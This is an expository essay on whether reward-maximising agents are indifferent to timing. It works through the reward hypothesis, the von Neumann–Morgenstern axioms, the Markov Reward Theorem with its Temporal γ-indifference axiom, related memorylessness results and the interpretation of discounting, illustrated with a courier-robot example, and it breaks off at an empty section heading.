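# Whether time-indifference is a substantive constraint on the preferences of reward-maximising agents

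## What does it mean to say that a reward-maximising agent does not care about timing?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems which learn from rewards. Such a system, an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that scores what has just happened. Its task is to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. People sometimes describe an agent of this kind as indifferent to time: a large reward counts for more than a small one, and a likely reward for more than an unlikely one, but it makes no difference when the reward comes. That description fits some reward-maximising agents and not others, because the usual practice is to give later rewards less weight. Whether a true and interesting claim survives the correction depends on which preferences a reward function can represent. Decision theory has exact answers to that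 question. ("Preference" and "caring" here mean only that the agent ranks one prospect above another. Nothing turns on feelings.)

### A courier robot

For example, suppose a courier robot can wait, deliver a parcel, or recharge at each step. Before it acts, it observes something, such as the state of its battery. A *transition* is one observation together with one action, and a *history* is a finite sequence of transitions. If we leave out the observations, "wait, wait, deliver" is a history of three transitions, and "deliver, wait, wait" is another. If t is a transition and h is a history, t·h is the history formed by putting t in front of h.

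Actions do not always succeed. Suppose the lift in the customer's building is out of order one day in five, and on those days the robot can only wait. Sending the robot out then gives an 80% chance of the history "deliver" and a 20% chance of the history "wait". A probability distribution over histories is called a *lottery*.

Now attach a *scalar reward*, a single number, to each step: 10 for a delivery, 0 for a wait, and −1 for a recharge, to cover the electricity. These rewards are *Markov*, meaning that each depends only on the latest transition and not on what came before. The *return* of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by whatever discount applies. With no discount, the lottery with the broken lift has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A *reward-maximising agent* is one whose preferences between lotteries match the ranking by expected return, so this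 robot would take the gamble over a certain 7 and turn it down for a certain 9. (Training a robot on these rewards does not guarantee that it becomes such an agent.)

### The reward hypothesis

Agents of this sort matter because of a conjecture that the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be properly understood as the attempt to maximise the expected total of a stream of numbers that the agent receives. If he is right, a person can always give a machine a goal in this form, however subtle the goal is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, add that if the hypothesis is true and intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined it, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to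 build AI. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, compare the hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis about computation, as a presupposition that frames a whole field.

People have goals about timing, such as getting a parcel before a birthday or taking medicine every eight hours. If the hypothesis is right that every goal can be expressed as rewards, and no reward-maximising agent can care when things happen, then nobody has such goals. At least one of these two claims therefore needs qualifying.

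Researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that call for risk aversion. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the matter as "axiomatically settled" by the work of Bowling and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to capture it, and decline to call the hypothesis true or false. These positions are closer than the titles suggest, because on their account a risk-averse task that no Markov reward can express breaks one of the conditions. The remaining disagreement is over whether a sensible goal may break them.

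### Four axioms that leave time out

To state the conditions, Bowling and colleagues read a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
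- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when each comes mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that a ranking satisfies all four if and only if there is a *utility function*, a number u(h) for each history h, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us find these numbers. If we assign "deliver" a utility of 1 and "recharge" a utility of 0, then the utility of "wait" is the probability p at which the robot is indifferent between a certain "wait" and a lottery that gives "deliver" with probability p and "recharge" otherwise. With the rewards above, p is 1/11.

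The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, like the choice of fixed points on a thermometer. The theorem determines u except for its scale and zero point. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue on these grounds that a reward of "7" means nothing apart from the ranking it helps to represent. Bowling and colleagues fix the zero by giving the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, a utility of 0, which leaves only the scale of the rewards undetermined.

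All four axioms have critics or awkward cases. Completeness rules out values that a person cannot compare, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask what common scale anyone would use to measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. Independence fails for some goals that engineers use every day. Suppose the courier's owner wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that average energy use stays under a cap. The owner prefers a plan that respects the cap to one that makes more deliveries but breaks it. But if each plan is mixed half and half with a third that uses very little energy, both mixtures may stay under the cap, and the owner then prefers the one with more deliveries. Bowling and colleagues work through a reversal of this kind.

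Neither these complaints nor the axioms have anything to do with time. The axioms treat each history as a single outcome with no inner structure. If we assign any numbers to the histories and rank lotteries by the expected number, the ranking satisfies all four axioms. For example, if one customer wants a delivery at exactly the third step, we can assign 1 to every history with a delivery in third place and 0 to the rest. Another customer dislikes two deliveries in a row, and a third wants the recharging left until last. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function for each of them.

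It is even possible to turn such a utility into rewards. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t, after a history h, as the change in utility that t brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Summing these rewards along a history cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. For the customer who wants a delivery at step three, the rewards along "wait, wait, deliver" are 0, 0, 1, and those along "deliver, wait, wait" are 0, 0, 0. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of these rewards cares only about timing. So indifference to timing does not follow from maximising expected utility or from adding up rewards.

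The trick works only because the same transition, a delivery, earns 1 in one history and 0 in another. The reward depends on the past, so it is not Markov. If each transition must have one fixed reward, the reward can no longer express the third-step customer's goal, at least while the robot's observations do not include the time. The indifference to timing comes from that requirement.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give several reasons for requiring rewards to be Markov in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and they match the ordinary idea of immediate worth, such as the price of a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the whole past are also hard to learn, because the number of possible pasts grows so quickly. The courier needs only three Markov rewards, one per transition, but has about 3.5 billion possible histories of twenty steps. However,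 Abel, Dabney and colleagues also prove that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that such rewards cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the designer takes care to include the relevant past in the state.

### Three strengths of the claim

Even with Markov rewards, "the agent does not care about timing" can mean three different things. For a history of transitions t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, they correspond to three formulas for the return:

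(a) Timing never matters: r(t₁) + r(t₂) + r(t₃) + …

(b) Timing matters only through a constant discount factor γ: r(t₁) + γ r(t₂) + γ² r(t₃) + …

(c) Timing matters only through a factor attached to each transition: r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …

Every factor lies between 0 and 1. Formula (a) is the special case of (b) with γ = 1, and (b) is the special case of (c) in which all transitions have the same factor. The claim therefore gets weaker from (a) to (c), and so admits more agents. The courier's returns show the difference. In the last column, a wait has a factor of 0.8 and the other two transitions have a factor of 1.

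| History | (a) γ = 1 | (b) γ = 0.9 | (c) γ(wait) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver, wait, wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| wait, wait, deliver | 10 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| deliver, recharge, recharge | 8 | 8.29 | 8 |
| recharge, recharge, deliver | 8 | 6.2 | 8 |

Version (a) is *strict time-indifference*, which means that reordering the transitions of a history in any way leaves the return unchanged. The indifference also holds when the robot runs with no fixed end. In that case, Bowling and colleagues compare two policies (rules for choosing actions) by their expected totals after n steps, and rank one at least as high as the other if its total is at least as high from some n onwards. If one robot delivers its only parcel at step 5 and another at step 500, and both otherwise only wait, both totals are 10 from step 500 onwards, so the two policies tie.

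A strictly time-indifferent robot may still hurry. If it has a hundred-step shift and more parcels than it can deliver, each wait uses up a step in which it could have earned 10. But it has no preference between two complete histories that contain the same transitions in a different order. So prompt behaviour is no evidence against (a). To test for (a), an observer would have to offer the robot a delay that did not reduce the number of deliveries it could make.

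Version (b) is the discounted utility model, which *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) traces to the economist Paul Samuelson. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 due in two steps is worth 8.1 now. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) says that economists chose the model because it is tractable, and that it follows from neither rationality nor the way people behave. An advantage of the model is that the relative importance of two future rewards stays the same as both draw nearer.

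A fixed discount factor is also too rigid to represent some preferences that look reasonable. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks along one of several levels and can jump down a level but never climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to seven paths and fits rewards to five of them under a fixed discount. The fitted rewards put the other two paths in the wrong order.

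In version (c) the size of the discount depends on what happens during the delay. If the courier's customers drift away while it idles in the street but have agreed in advance to charging stops, two waits cut the contribution of a later delivery from 10 to 6.4, while two recharges leave it at 10 and cost only the electricity. A factor of 0 makes everything afterwards irrelevant, which suits a task that ends, such as the last delivery before the robot is scrapped. Bowling and colleagues adopt this transition-dependent discount and prove that a ranking has this form exactly when it satisfies the four axioms above and a fifth, *Temporal γ-indifference*. The agent in (c) can be more impatient about some kinds of delay than others, but a wait must shrink the gap between any two futures by the same fifth.

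The common wording, that a reward-maximising agent cares about "size and probability, not timing", literally fits only (a). Under (b) and (c), a delivery of the same size and probability can be worth less because it comes later. The wording has no obvious author. The "size and probability" half goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, quoted by Lambert in *Lecture 8*, which tells anyone pursuing a good to weigh the good itself and the probability that it happens. The passage does not mention timing. The "not timing" half resembles a warning in *Time Consistent Discounting* that the plain sum of rewards treats them as "equally valuable irrespective of the time at which they are received". That warning is a reason for discounting, and it applies only to the undiscounted sum.

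Researchers at Indiana University observe that a small reward soon and a larger one much later can look alike once a learning system has reduced the future to a single number. This means that the estimate of value doesn't record when a reward arrives, which is different from the agent not caring about timing. An agent with such estimates may still prefer the earlier of two equal rewards, and under (b) it does.

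The general form of the slogan doesn't come from Bowling and colleagues either. They say their fifth axiom requires indifference to delay when every discount factor equals 1, and their theorem also covers discounted cases. Hadi (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a report of a talk on the subject, describes the same axiom as requiring discounting to stay consistent over time. An agent can meet that requirement and still strongly prefer earlier rewards.

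## Which condition on preferences does a scalar reward function impose?

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow every pattern of preference about timing. Markov rewards rule some of these patterns out because they require a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, this axiom requires that putting the same transition before two prospects scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on the transition. To state this exactly, we need a way to compare strengths of preference using only the agent's rankings of lotteries.

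### Measuring strength of preference with lotteries

Suppose the courier robot can also deliver leaflets, for a reward of 2. A parcel is still worth 10 and a wait 0. The courier then prefers a parcel to a leaflet by 8, and a leaflet to a wait by 2, so the first preference is four times as strong as the second. An observer who cannot see these numbers can still find the ratio by offering the courier a choice between a guaranteed leaflet and a gamble that gives a parcel with some probability and a wait otherwise. The courier is indifferent only when the chance of a parcel is one in five, because a fifth of 10 is 2.

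Bowling and colleagues use the general form of this test. Take lotteries A, B, C and D, with A preferred to B and C preferred to D. In terms of utility, A beats B by α times as much as C beats D when

u(A) − u(B) = α (u(C) − u(D))

Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + α u(D) = u(B) + α u(C). If we then divide by 1 + α, the weights on each side add up to 1, as probabilities must:

1/(1+α) u(A) + α/(1+α) u(D) = 1/(1+α) u(B) + α/(1+α) u(C)

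Each side is now the expected utility of a lottery, so we can drop the utilities and write an indifference, with ~ for "exactly as good as":

1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C

In the leaflet example, A is the parcel, B and C are both the leaflet, D is the wait and α is 4. The left-hand side is then the one-in-five gamble, and the right-hand side is a leaflet for certain.

### The axiom

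Now let A and B be any two prospects and t any transition, and write t·A for the lottery A with t put in front of every history it might produce. We want t·A to beat t·B by γ(t) times as much as A beats B. Substituting into the formula above, and writing p for the weight 1/(1+γ(t)), gives Temporal γ-indifference:

p (t·A) + (1−p) B ~ p (t·B) + (1−p) A

This must hold for every transition and every pair of prospects. Each transition t has a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, that must be the same for all pairs.

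For example, let A be the parcel, B the leaflet and t a wait. The left-hand lottery gives either "wait, parcel" or "leaflet", and the right-hand lottery gives either "wait, leaflet" or "parcel". If γ is 1, a wait doesn't reduce the value of what follows it. The odds in the axiom are then even, and both lotteries are worth half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6.

If γ is 0.9, waiting cuts the parcel's value from 10 to 9 and the leaflet's from 2 to 1.8. At even odds, the courier would now rather delay the leaflet, because that loses 0.2 instead of 1. The two options tie again under the axiom's odds, which give the delayed item a probability of 1/1.9 (about 53%) and the other item 0.9/1.9 (about 47%). Delaying the parcel is then worth (9 + 0.9 × 2)/1.9, and delaying the leaflet is worth (1.8 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9. Both equal 10.8/1.9, or about 5.68.

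| Expected utility | γ = 1, even odds | γ = 0.9, even odds | γ = 0.9, odds of 1/1.9 and 0.9/1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that delays the parcel | 6 | 5.5 | 5.68 |
| Lottery that delays the leaflet | 6 | 5.9 | 5.68 |

Bowling and colleagues give their own reading of the case in which γ is 1 for every transition. The agent has to go through the transition whichever history it precedes, so the axiom requires the agent not to mind which of the two histories is delayed, even if it likes one of them far more. (Strictly, the agent goes through the transition with probability one half. What matters is that the probability is the same in both lotteries.)

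The axiom allows the courier to mind delay. Suppose each wait has a reward of −3 and γ is still 1. The courier will give up as much as 3 in reward to avoid a wait, but the −3 lowers both lotteries by the same 1.5, so they still tie and the axiom still holds. The courier cannot, however, mind waiting for a parcel more than it minds waiting for a leaflet.

The axiom is restrictive mainly because one number must work for all pairs. For example, a customer might want one parcel and not care when it comes. The first parcel is worth 10 more than the empty history, further parcels add nothing, and each recharge is worth −1 whenever it happens. An earlier parcel reduces the advantage of a parcel over the empty history from 10 to 0, so γ(parcel) would have to be 0. But a recharge is worse than the empty history by 1 whether or not a parcel has come first, so γ(parcel) would have to be 1. Since γ(parcel)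 cannot be both, no Markov reward can express this customer's preferences.

The customer who wants only one parcel has no preferences about timing, since any reordering of a history is just as good, but still violates Temporal γ-indifference. The condition therefore excludes more than its name suggests. It allows the past to change the value of the future only by adding a fixed amount and scaling all differences in value equally. Preferences about dates and delays often violate it too.

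### The Markov Reward Theorem

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues spells out what the five axioms secure. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ, with values from 0 to 1, such that:

1. The empty history has a utility of 0.
2. For every transition t and history h, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).
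3. The agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when u(A) is at least u(B).
4. The utility of a lottery is the expected utility of the histories it may produce.

Only the second property concerns time. Applying it step by step along a history gives the sum in version (c) of the slogan.

The proof is short. Suppose a preference relation satisfies the five axioms. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem it has a utility function, and we can choose the one that gives the empty history 0. Define the reward r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Then take the fifth axiom and let A be some history h and B the empty history, so that t·B is simply t. The two lotteries tie, so their expected utilities are equal:

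1/(1+γ(t)) u(t·h) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) × 0 = 1/(1+γ(t)) u(t) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) u(h)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), as required. The argument uses the axiom only for comparisons with the empty history. Given the other four axioms, those comparisons determine all the others.

Conversely, suppose the rewards and discounts exist. The first four axioms hold because the agent maximises expected utility. For the fifth, averaging extends the second property from single histories to lotteries, so u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A) for any lottery A. Hence, for any lotteries A and B, u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t) u(B) both equal r(t). Equating them, rearranging the terms and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the axiom.

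In the 2023 conference version, Bowling and colleagues checked this direction only for single histories, although the axiom is about lotteries. In their revised text, they add the averaging step as a lemma and point to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The theorem leaves only the scale of the rewards free. Adding 1 to every reward can change the preferences, because a longer history gains more than a shorter one. The discount function is unique if the agent prefers something to something else, because two different values of γ(t) could both satisfy the axiom only if the agent were indifferent between every A and B.

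So the discount is part of the goal, and a designer who knows the preferences does not choose it separately. If the preferences give every transition a factor of 1, the agent maximises total reward. In a task that never ends, this total may grow without limit, but Bowling and colleagues show that a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually reaches a higher total and stays ahead, so their account covers average reward too.

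The preferences can belong to either the agent or its designer. Bowling and colleagues first prove the theorem for an agent that pursues its own goals, then extend it to a designer who holds the preferences and sends the agent a reward. In the second case, the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes.

The theorem covers rankings of lotteries over finite histories, so comparing policies that may run forever requires an extra assumption. Bowling and colleagues assume a rule that compares policies from some step onwards. Abel and Ho (Abel also co-authored the theorem) call this a natural view and "just one choice". A different rule could change which policies tie or which ones the agent can compare, but it would not change the five axioms on finite lotteries.

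The "only if" half of the theorem matters most to anyone designing an agent. A designer who gives an agent a Markov reward function to maximise has given it a goal that obeys all five axioms, even if the designer has never heard of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that researchers should learn what the axioms require, so that they know what they give up by using a reward.

### Recovering the rewards from choices

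Bowling and colleagues also use the proof to give an algorithm for finding the rewards. It needs only the empty history, the one-step histories, and those that repeat a single transition twice, which makes nine histories for the courier with leaflets. The algorithm sorts these by preference. To find each history's utility, it compares the history with a mixture of the best and the worst, as continuity allows, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent between the two. It then shifts the scale so that the empty history has utility 0. The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions.

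The reward r(t) is then the utility of t on its own. For the discount, the second property of the theorem gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t) r(t), so

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

If two parcels in a row are worth 19 and one is worth 10, the factor for a parcel is 0.9. The formula also works for unpleasant transitions. If one recharge is worth −1 and two in a row are worth −1.9, the factor is again 0.9.

The formula fails when u(t) is 0, because it then divides zero by zero. This happens with the courier's waits, where the discount matters most. One wait and two waits are both worth 0, whatever the discount. The printed algorithm has no separate step for this case. A transition worth almost nothing is nearly as troublesome, because the search for indifference stops once it is within a tolerance. If a leaflet were worth 0.1 and the measurements could be off by 0.05, we could learn very little from the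 ratio.

The repair is to put t in front of something that does matter. For any history h whose utility is not 0, the same property gives

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h)

If "wait, parcel" is worth 9, the factor for a wait is (9 − 0)/10 = 0.9. When no such h exists, the agent is indifferent between all histories and the discount makes no difference. The theorem holds in both cases because its proof never divides by u(t).

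The algorithm also assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms. Given the customer who wants only one parcel, it would find that two parcels are worth the same as one and set γ(parcel) to 0. The resulting agent would be indifferent to every recharge after the first parcel, although the customer minds each of them. Comparing a parcel followed by a recharge with a parcel alone would reveal the mistake, but the algorithm never makes that comparison.

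### Memorylessness and additivity

A year before the conference version of this theorem, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a very similar result from a condition that is easier to grasp. They study an agent in a world where the effects of an action depend only on the current state. Their axiom of memorylessness is that, when the agent compares two futures that start from the same state, it can ignore how it got there. It prefers one future to another after a given past exactly when it prefers that future without the past. (They note a resemblance to stationarity, a condition that the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1960.)

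The memorylessness axiom mentions only rankings, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that it forces utility into the form u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. For any fixed transition t, memorylessness means that the utilities u(t·h) rank lotteries over futures h in the same way as the utilities u(h). By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the two sets of utilities can then differ only in scale and zero point, with m(t) as the change of scale and r(t) as the shift.

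Memorylessness has to apply to lotteries, because a wait can change the relative values of outcomes without changing their order. Suppose a parcel, a leaflet and nothing are worth 10, 2 and 0 without a wait, and 9, 5 and 0 after one, so their order stays the same. Now suppose the agent chooses between a guaranteed leaflet and a gamble with a 30% chance of a parcel and otherwise nothing. Without the wait, the gamble is worth 3 and the leaflet 2, so the agent gambles. After the wait, the gamble is worth 2.7 and the leaflet 5, so it takes the leaflet. Memorylessness forbids this change in the ranking of lotteries.

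Memorylessness greatly reduces the number of values needed to specify the agent's preferences. The courier with leaflets has about a trillion possible histories of twenty steps, and the first four axioms alone would let each have its own utility. With memorylessness, a reward and a multiplier for each of the four transitions determine all these utilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, if the long-run values exist, the agent also has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

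Unlike γ, the multiplier m may exceed 1. If each wait multiplied the value of what follows by 1.1, a parcel would be worth 11 after one wait and more than 21 after eight. A courier with no deadline would always do better to wait once more, so it would have no best plan. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid this by assuming that the long-run values exist. Bowling and colleagues avoid it by including an upper limit of 1 in their axiom. That limit is a separate assumption, since the algebra of their proof works without it.

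In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the same formula by a third route, which goes back to his 2019 work. He combines the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with dynamic consistency, which requires that an agent prefer "take this action, then follow plan one" to "take this action, then follow plan two" exactly when it expects plan one to be worth more in the states the action leads to. Each action again has a reward and a multiplier, which may exceed 1. Pitis calls actions with multipliers above 1 "amplifying" and adds an axiom about long horizons to keep their values well defined.

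Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain an undiscounted sum by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. The axiom concerns two gambles. The first gives a certain past followed by future L with probability p, and otherwise gives N. The second gives the same past followed by future M with probability p, and otherwise gives K. Additivity requires the agent's preference between the gambles to stay the same when that past is replaced with a different one in both. Since the gap in value between L and M is always compared with the fixed gap between N and K, it must be the same size after every past.

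It follows quickly that the multiplier is 1. An even chance of h or nothing is the same lottery as an even chance of nothing or h, so the agent is indifferent between them. Now put t in front of h in one lottery, and in front of one "nothing" in the other, leaving the remaining halves alone. By additivity the tie survives:

½ (t·h) + ½ (nothing) ~ ½ t + ½ h

In terms of utilities, r(t) + m(t) u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not 0. This proof uses the lotteries from Temporal γ-indifference, with γ = 1 and the empty history as one of the prospects. Bowling and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

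Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret, and they mention an alternative that R. F. Meyer discussed in 1976. In this alternative, a coin toss decides which of two days the agent gets, each made up of a morning and an afternoon. Under Meyer's condition, the agent does not mind which morning is paired with which afternoon. If one morning consists of a single wait and the other is empty, this becomes the γ = 1 axiom of Bowling and colleagues, under which the agent does not mind which history is delayed.

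Additivity rules out some preferences that memorylessness allows. Suppose the courier can choose between a rude errand, which pays 3 but drives away half the customers and so has a multiplier of 0.5, and a polite errand, which pays 2 and has a multiplier of 1. Afterwards there is a job worth 10 or a job worth 8. The courier prefers the rude errand to the polite one, and the job worth 10 to the job worth 8. Yet the rude errand followed by the better job is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while the polite errand followed by the worse job is worth 2 + 8 = 10. Memorylessness and Temporal γ-indifference both allow these preferences, but additivity does not, because replacing both parts of a plain sum with better ones always increases the total.

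Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an even stricter condition, path-obliviousness, under which only the starting and final states matter. They suggest that this suits chess and freestyle swimming but not diving, where what matters is how the athlete enters the water. An additive agent can still care about the path, because each transition keeps its own reward wherever it occurs.

### Events after which nothing matters

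Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to Temporal γ-indifference if γ may be any non-negative number. This is correct except when γ is 0. Suppose "scrap" is the transition in which the courier's owner sends it to the scrapyard, and γ(scrap) is 0. The courier prefers a parcel to a leaflet, but after being scrapped it gains nothing from either, so it is indifferent between "scrap, parcel" and "scrap, leaflet". Temporal γ-indifference holds here, but memorylessness fails because it requires the preference to stay the same whatever came before. The published proof that Temporal γ-indifference implies memorylessness assumes that γ(t) is greater than 0, so it doesn't cover this case.

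The exception matters because many tasks end, and a reward function needs a way to mark the end. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) handles it by splitting memorylessness into two cases. Each event (the paper's word for what the agent observes at a step) either leaves the ranking of all future lotteries unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between all of them. An event of the second kind is *terminal* and has a multiplier of 0. Every other event has a positive multiplier.

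With this repair, memorylessness corresponds exactly to multipliers of 0 or more. Temporal γ-indifference is then the repaired condition plus the requirement that no multiplier exceed 1. The preferences of the customer who wants a single parcel still violate the axiom. Under either version, an event must preserve the ranking of futures or make them all equal. A first parcel does neither, because it ends that customer's interest in parcels but not in recharges.

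### Changing the other axioms

If the time condition followed from some other axiom, an agent could avoid it by rejecting that axiom. Continuity is a natural candidate, because some goals violate it. Suppose the courier's owner puts safety first, so that no number of deliveries makes up for any increase in the chance of hitting a pedestrian. Then no mixture of a parcel and a collision is as good as a leaflet without being better. A mixture with any chance of a collision is worse than the leaflet, and one with no chance of a collision is a certain parcel, which is better.

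The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, expected utility gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single utility. The agent compares two lists in *lexicographic* order, as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second number only if the first numbers are equal. For the safety-first courier, a collision might be (−1, 0), a parcel (0, 10) and a leaflet (0, 2).

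Shakerinava and colleagues combine Hausner's theorem with Temporal γ-indifference, using one constant γ. They prove that the equation u(t·h) = r(t) + γ u(h) still holds, with u and r now lists of numbers. The proof has the same steps as before, and the two lotteries tie on each number in the list separately. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a wait worth (0, 0), delaying the collision with probability 1/1.9 and otherwise getting the parcel gives (−0.9/1.9, 9/1.9). Delaying the parcel with probability 1/1.9 and otherwise getting the collision gives the same pair.

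So an agent can obey the time condition and violate continuity. The customer who wants a delivery at exactly the third step violates the time condition but satisfies continuity and the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Since neither axiom implies the other, an objection to one is not by itself an objection to the other.

Without continuity, however, memorylessness and Temporal γ-indifference differ more. When utilities are single numbers, the two conditions differ only in the permitted size of the multiplier. When utilities are lists, Temporal γ-indifference still requires every number in the list to shrink by the same factor. If that factor is 0.9, postponing a certain collision by one step changes its utility from (−1, 0) to (−0.9, 0), and the courier would sacrifice any number of parcels for the postponement. Memorylessness allows the multiplier to be a matrix, a grid of numbers that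 can change the entries of the list in different ways.

Shakerinava and colleagues use this freedom in a model with one unacceptable outcome. The first number in the list is minus the probability of that outcome, and it is never discounted. The second number is ordinary utility, which may be discounted. A single discount factor could not describe both of the courier's attitudes in this model. The courier does not care whether a collision that is sure to happen comes at step 2 or step 200, but it can still prefer a parcel at step 2 to one at step 200.

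Pitis loosens a different axiom, independence. Many learning systems choose their actions partly at random and receive a bonus for keeping several options in play. The bonus makes a choice between actions worth more than the average value of those actions, which violates independence. Pitis therefore applies independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The value of an action is still its reward plus a multiplier times the expected value of what follows. Pitis derives this form from the axioms for fixed plans, but explicitly assumes it for agents that choose at random. The result therefore shows that this time structure is compatible with such a bonus, but not that the weaker axioms require the structure.

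## Does discounting let the agent care about time?

Most reward-maximising agents that people build discount future rewards, so the slogan "size and probability, not timing" is not literally true of them. A defender of the slogan can reply that the discount is itself a probability. Even if that reply fails, discounting may let an agent care about time only in a narrow way.

### Constant discounting and stationarity

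Samuelson's 1937 paper is the usual source for the constant discount factor, but its main subject was the measurement of utility. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson came to choice over time indirectly.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started instead from conditions on preferences over consumption programmes that go on for ever. One condition, stationarity, requires the ranking of two programmes to stay the same when both are delayed by one period and the same first period is put in front of each. Koopmans showed that stationarity and a few other simple conditions, such as continuity, imply impatience for at least some broad classes of programmes. Epstein (1983) extended the approach from riskless programmes to lotteries.

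The courier shows why an endless future makes trouble for an agent that doesn't discount. A parcel at every step for ever has an infinite total, and so does a parcel at every second step, so the totals cannot rank the two. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 and the second 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53. (Bowling and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing totals over finite stretches.)

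### A discount as a chance of stopping

Suppose the courier does not discount, but has a 10% chance of breaking down permanently at the end of each step. It collects a parcel due after five waits only if it survives all five. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the parcel's expected value is 5.9. A courier that never breaks down but has a discount factor of 0.9 per step also values the parcel at 5.9.

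The match holds for whole streams of reward. The undiscounted courier reaches step n with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is the weight the discounting courier gives to the reward at step n. The match also holds when the discount depends on the transition, if we read γ(t) as the chance of surviving t. A factor of 0.8 for a wait then means that the courier has a one-in-five chance of not surviving the wait. So every agent covered by the Markov Reward Theorem makes the same choices as some undiscounted agent in a more dangerous world.

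On this reading, the agent may die at any step and does not care what happens after its death. Lattimore and Hutter mention it in *Time Consistent Discounting* as a philosophical justification for constant discounting. They also report a more radical view, that an explicit discount is unnecessary because the environment can already contain the risks of delay. Their practical reservation about that view is that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

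This only partly supports the slogan, because the twins agree only when the undiscounted courier risks breaking down and the discounting one does not. If both are guaranteed not to break down, the undiscounted courier values the parcel after five waits at 10, while the discounting one still values it at 5.9. The slogan was about preferences between lotteries over histories, and here the two agents value the same certain history differently. When the risk is real, an undiscounted agent already allows for it, so adding a discount of 0.9 would count the risk twice and cut the parcel's value to about 3.5.

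The reading is also doubtful as an account of where discounting comes from. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give three broad origins: impatience itself, the risk of never collecting the reward, and a standard of value that changes with time, as when inflation erodes a payment. They report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals. They add that designers in reinforcement learning mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience.

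This reading shows that discounting adds little. An undiscounted agent that faces a known risk of each step being the last wants rewards early and penalties late, but it has no reason to want a delivery at exactly the third step. The corresponding discounting agent ranks plans in the same way, so it has no such reason either. This supports the weaker claim that a reward-maximising agent cares about timing only as an undiscounted agent would under such a risk.

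### Discounts that depend on what happens

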